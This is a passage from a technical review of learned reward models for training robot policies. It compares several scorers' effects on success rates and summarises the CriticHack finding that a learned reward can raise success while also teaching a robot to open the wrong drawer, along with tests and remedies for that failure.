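*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several scorers in one simulated set-up. Training started from a general robot policy fine-tuned on demonstrations and ran for about 768,000 steps, with a new reward from the scorer every ten steps.

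| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Policies trained with TOPReward and RoboReward performed worse than the starting policy. RoboReward was trained to grade complete attempts but had to score unfinished ones here, which may explain why it did much better on Lee and colleagues' robot. The results in the table are tentative because each row comes from one trained policy and even the simulator's reward added only 5 points.

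VOC would have predicted this order poorly. On RoboValue, a version of TOPReward had a higher VOC than Robometer or RoboReward. Cycle-VOC, which also uses the video played backwards, ranks the three in the same order as the training results, with Robometer first and TOPReward last. But three scorers can be ordered in only six ways, so this match is weak support for Cycle-VOC.

### Choosing what to imitate

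A progress score can also decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate. Ma and colleagues used the values from Generative Value Learning (GVL) in this way, with a method called advantage-weighted regression. The policy learns to copy the actions in a set of demonstrations, but the action at frame *k* counts with the weight

$$w_k=\exp\bigl(\eta\,(v_{k+1}-v_k)\bigr)$$

where *v* is the progress score and η sets the strength of the weighting. With η = 10, an action followed by a rise of 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as one followed by no change, and an action followed by a fall of 0.1 counts 0.37 times as much.

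The experiment covered seven real tasks for a two-armed robot, with ten trials of each policy per task. GVL had one example in its prompt. All the demonstrations were successful, so the weights could only favour the better moments within them.

| Task | VOC | Successes with weighting | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 7 | 5 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 9 | 6.5 |
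| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 7 | 6 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 4.67 | 7 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 4 | 6 |

The correlation between VOC and improvement is 0.82 across the seven tasks, consistent with the clear relation that Ma and colleagues see. But it depends entirely on two tasks, the drawer and the gears, where the camera didn't show enough detail. Across the other five, the correlation is about −0.05.

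The individual results are also uncertain. Even if two policies have the same 60 per cent success rate, their results over ten trials will differ by at least two successes about half the time. Over all seven tasks, weighting raised the total only from 37.5 to about 40 successes out of 70. At most, one can conclude that weights from badly ordered scores may do harm. The results can't show that a high VOC predicts a better policy.

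GVL also helped discard failed attempts. On six simulated tasks, policies that imitated only attempts with a VOC above a threshold did better than policies that imitated every attempt, for every threshold Ma and colleagues tried. Filtering attempts by asking the same model directly whether each had succeeded often made the policy worse. On the likelier reading of their figures, this filter removed about two-thirds of the successful attempts. Losing those examples explains the result better than the failures the filter let through, which Ma and colleagues blame.

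Wu and colleagues tested a similar method on attempts that included failures. For each of four real tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by a policy, scored about ten frames from each and averaged the three highest scores. They then trained the policy to imitate extra copies of the best attempts and the opening parts of fairly good ones, leaving out the rest.

| Task | Before | Scores from untuned Qwen3-VL | Scores from Wu and colleagues' model |
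|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe in bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can on cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

With 60 test trials per figure, the large changes are unlikely to be chance. The same untuned model nearly solved one task and cut success on another by more than half, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how the model will do on another. The three highest scores also don't reflect any progress lost after the peak. The method limits this problem by cutting the fairly good attempts shortly after their peak, but it copies the best attempts in full.

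### The wrong drawer

In all these experiments, the researchers judged the reward by whether success went up. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that success can go up while the policy also learns a particular kind of failure.

In the main simulated task, the robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task but opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts, and 14.1 per cent were wrong-object failures.

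Each training run covered 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In the standard version, the scorer gave one reward at the end of each attempt and did not change during training. Control runs used the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer was open. The table gives the change after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
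| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

All five runs with Robometer raised both success and wrong-object failures. The effect carried over to a real robot arm, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's measure. Judged by success alone, both rewards would have appeared to work.

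Robometer's published recipe discourages hovering by applying a small penalty at every step and ending the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. But on this task, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures triggered the stopping rule, compared with only 73 per cent of successes, so removing the incentive to hover doesn't correct a wrong ranking of end states.

This happened because most of the starting policy's failures achieved little, and Robometer scored them low. It gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored slightly below success but far above a typical attempt.

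Luo and colleagues express this with a standard result about training that penalises departures from the starting policy π<sub>0</sub>. The best policy under such a penalty produces attempt *x* with probability

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose every attempt scored exactly the average for its type, and β were 0.3. Success would rise from 17 to 38 per cent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 28 per cent, both at the expense of the low-scoring failures.

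When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. With stronger training, the highest scores matter most. In a separate experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each leading to different movements. In two runs, it settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-object failures became dominant, and success fell.

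Using a scorer only to choose among a few possible actions probably exploits its errors less than training a policy on its scores. Sudhakar and colleagues report that when their model chose from several predicted outcomes, success rose by an average of 11 per cent on real tasks and 5.9 per cent in simulation.

### Tests that would have given a warning

Ordinary success-failure separation would not have revealed the problem. Robometer ranked a success above a failure in 85 per cent of pairs from the starting policy's attempts. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure is a weighted average:

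$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.85$$

Robometer ranked successes above wrong-object failures only 53.9 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 91.4 per cent for other failures. For a second starting policy, which had already been trained on learned rewards, the rate for wrong-object failures was below 40 per cent. Reporting how well the reward separated successes from each type of failure would have revealed this weakness.

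VOC and Cycle-VOC couldn't have exposed this problem because they use only successful recordings. The false-credit test in RRM-Bench-1K would even have been reassuring, since Robometer rarely gave false credit there. RoboValue's test that changes the object in the instruction comes closest to revealing the problem. Robometer preferred the correct object in 54.3 per cent of comparisons, almost the same as its result with the drawers.

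Results on a general benchmark still don't show which policies will be affected. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar-looking cube nearby. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two starting positions. When the similar-looking cube started there, training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. When the two cubes swapped places, training eliminated these failures and raised success to 88 per cent.

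They had predicted both results from the starting policy's attempts. They run that policy once, label and score the attempts, and check whether wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. This check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, and its predictions were right in all nine of their studies. They made seven of the nine predictions before training.

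Their remedy requires a simulator during training. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, re-render the images and score them with Robometer. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The evidence covers just two tasks, and in both the starting policy already chose the wrong object fairly often. If a policy rarely made this error, training would have less of it to amplify.

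Other failures are harder to label than a wrong drawer. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human rankings of robot attempts in RoboArena. For picking and placing, the models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs of attempts. For tool use, agreement fell to 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In their own recording, the robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

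Tian and colleagues trained no policies, so we can only infer that these errors would harm training, but the inference is reasonable. If a robot earns the same reward whether or not it hits the bowl, the reward doesn't teach it to avoid the bowl. Their method of comparison may also explain part of the disagreement. They added up each model's scores over the whole attempt, so a long failure could earn more than a quick success, as in the hovering example.
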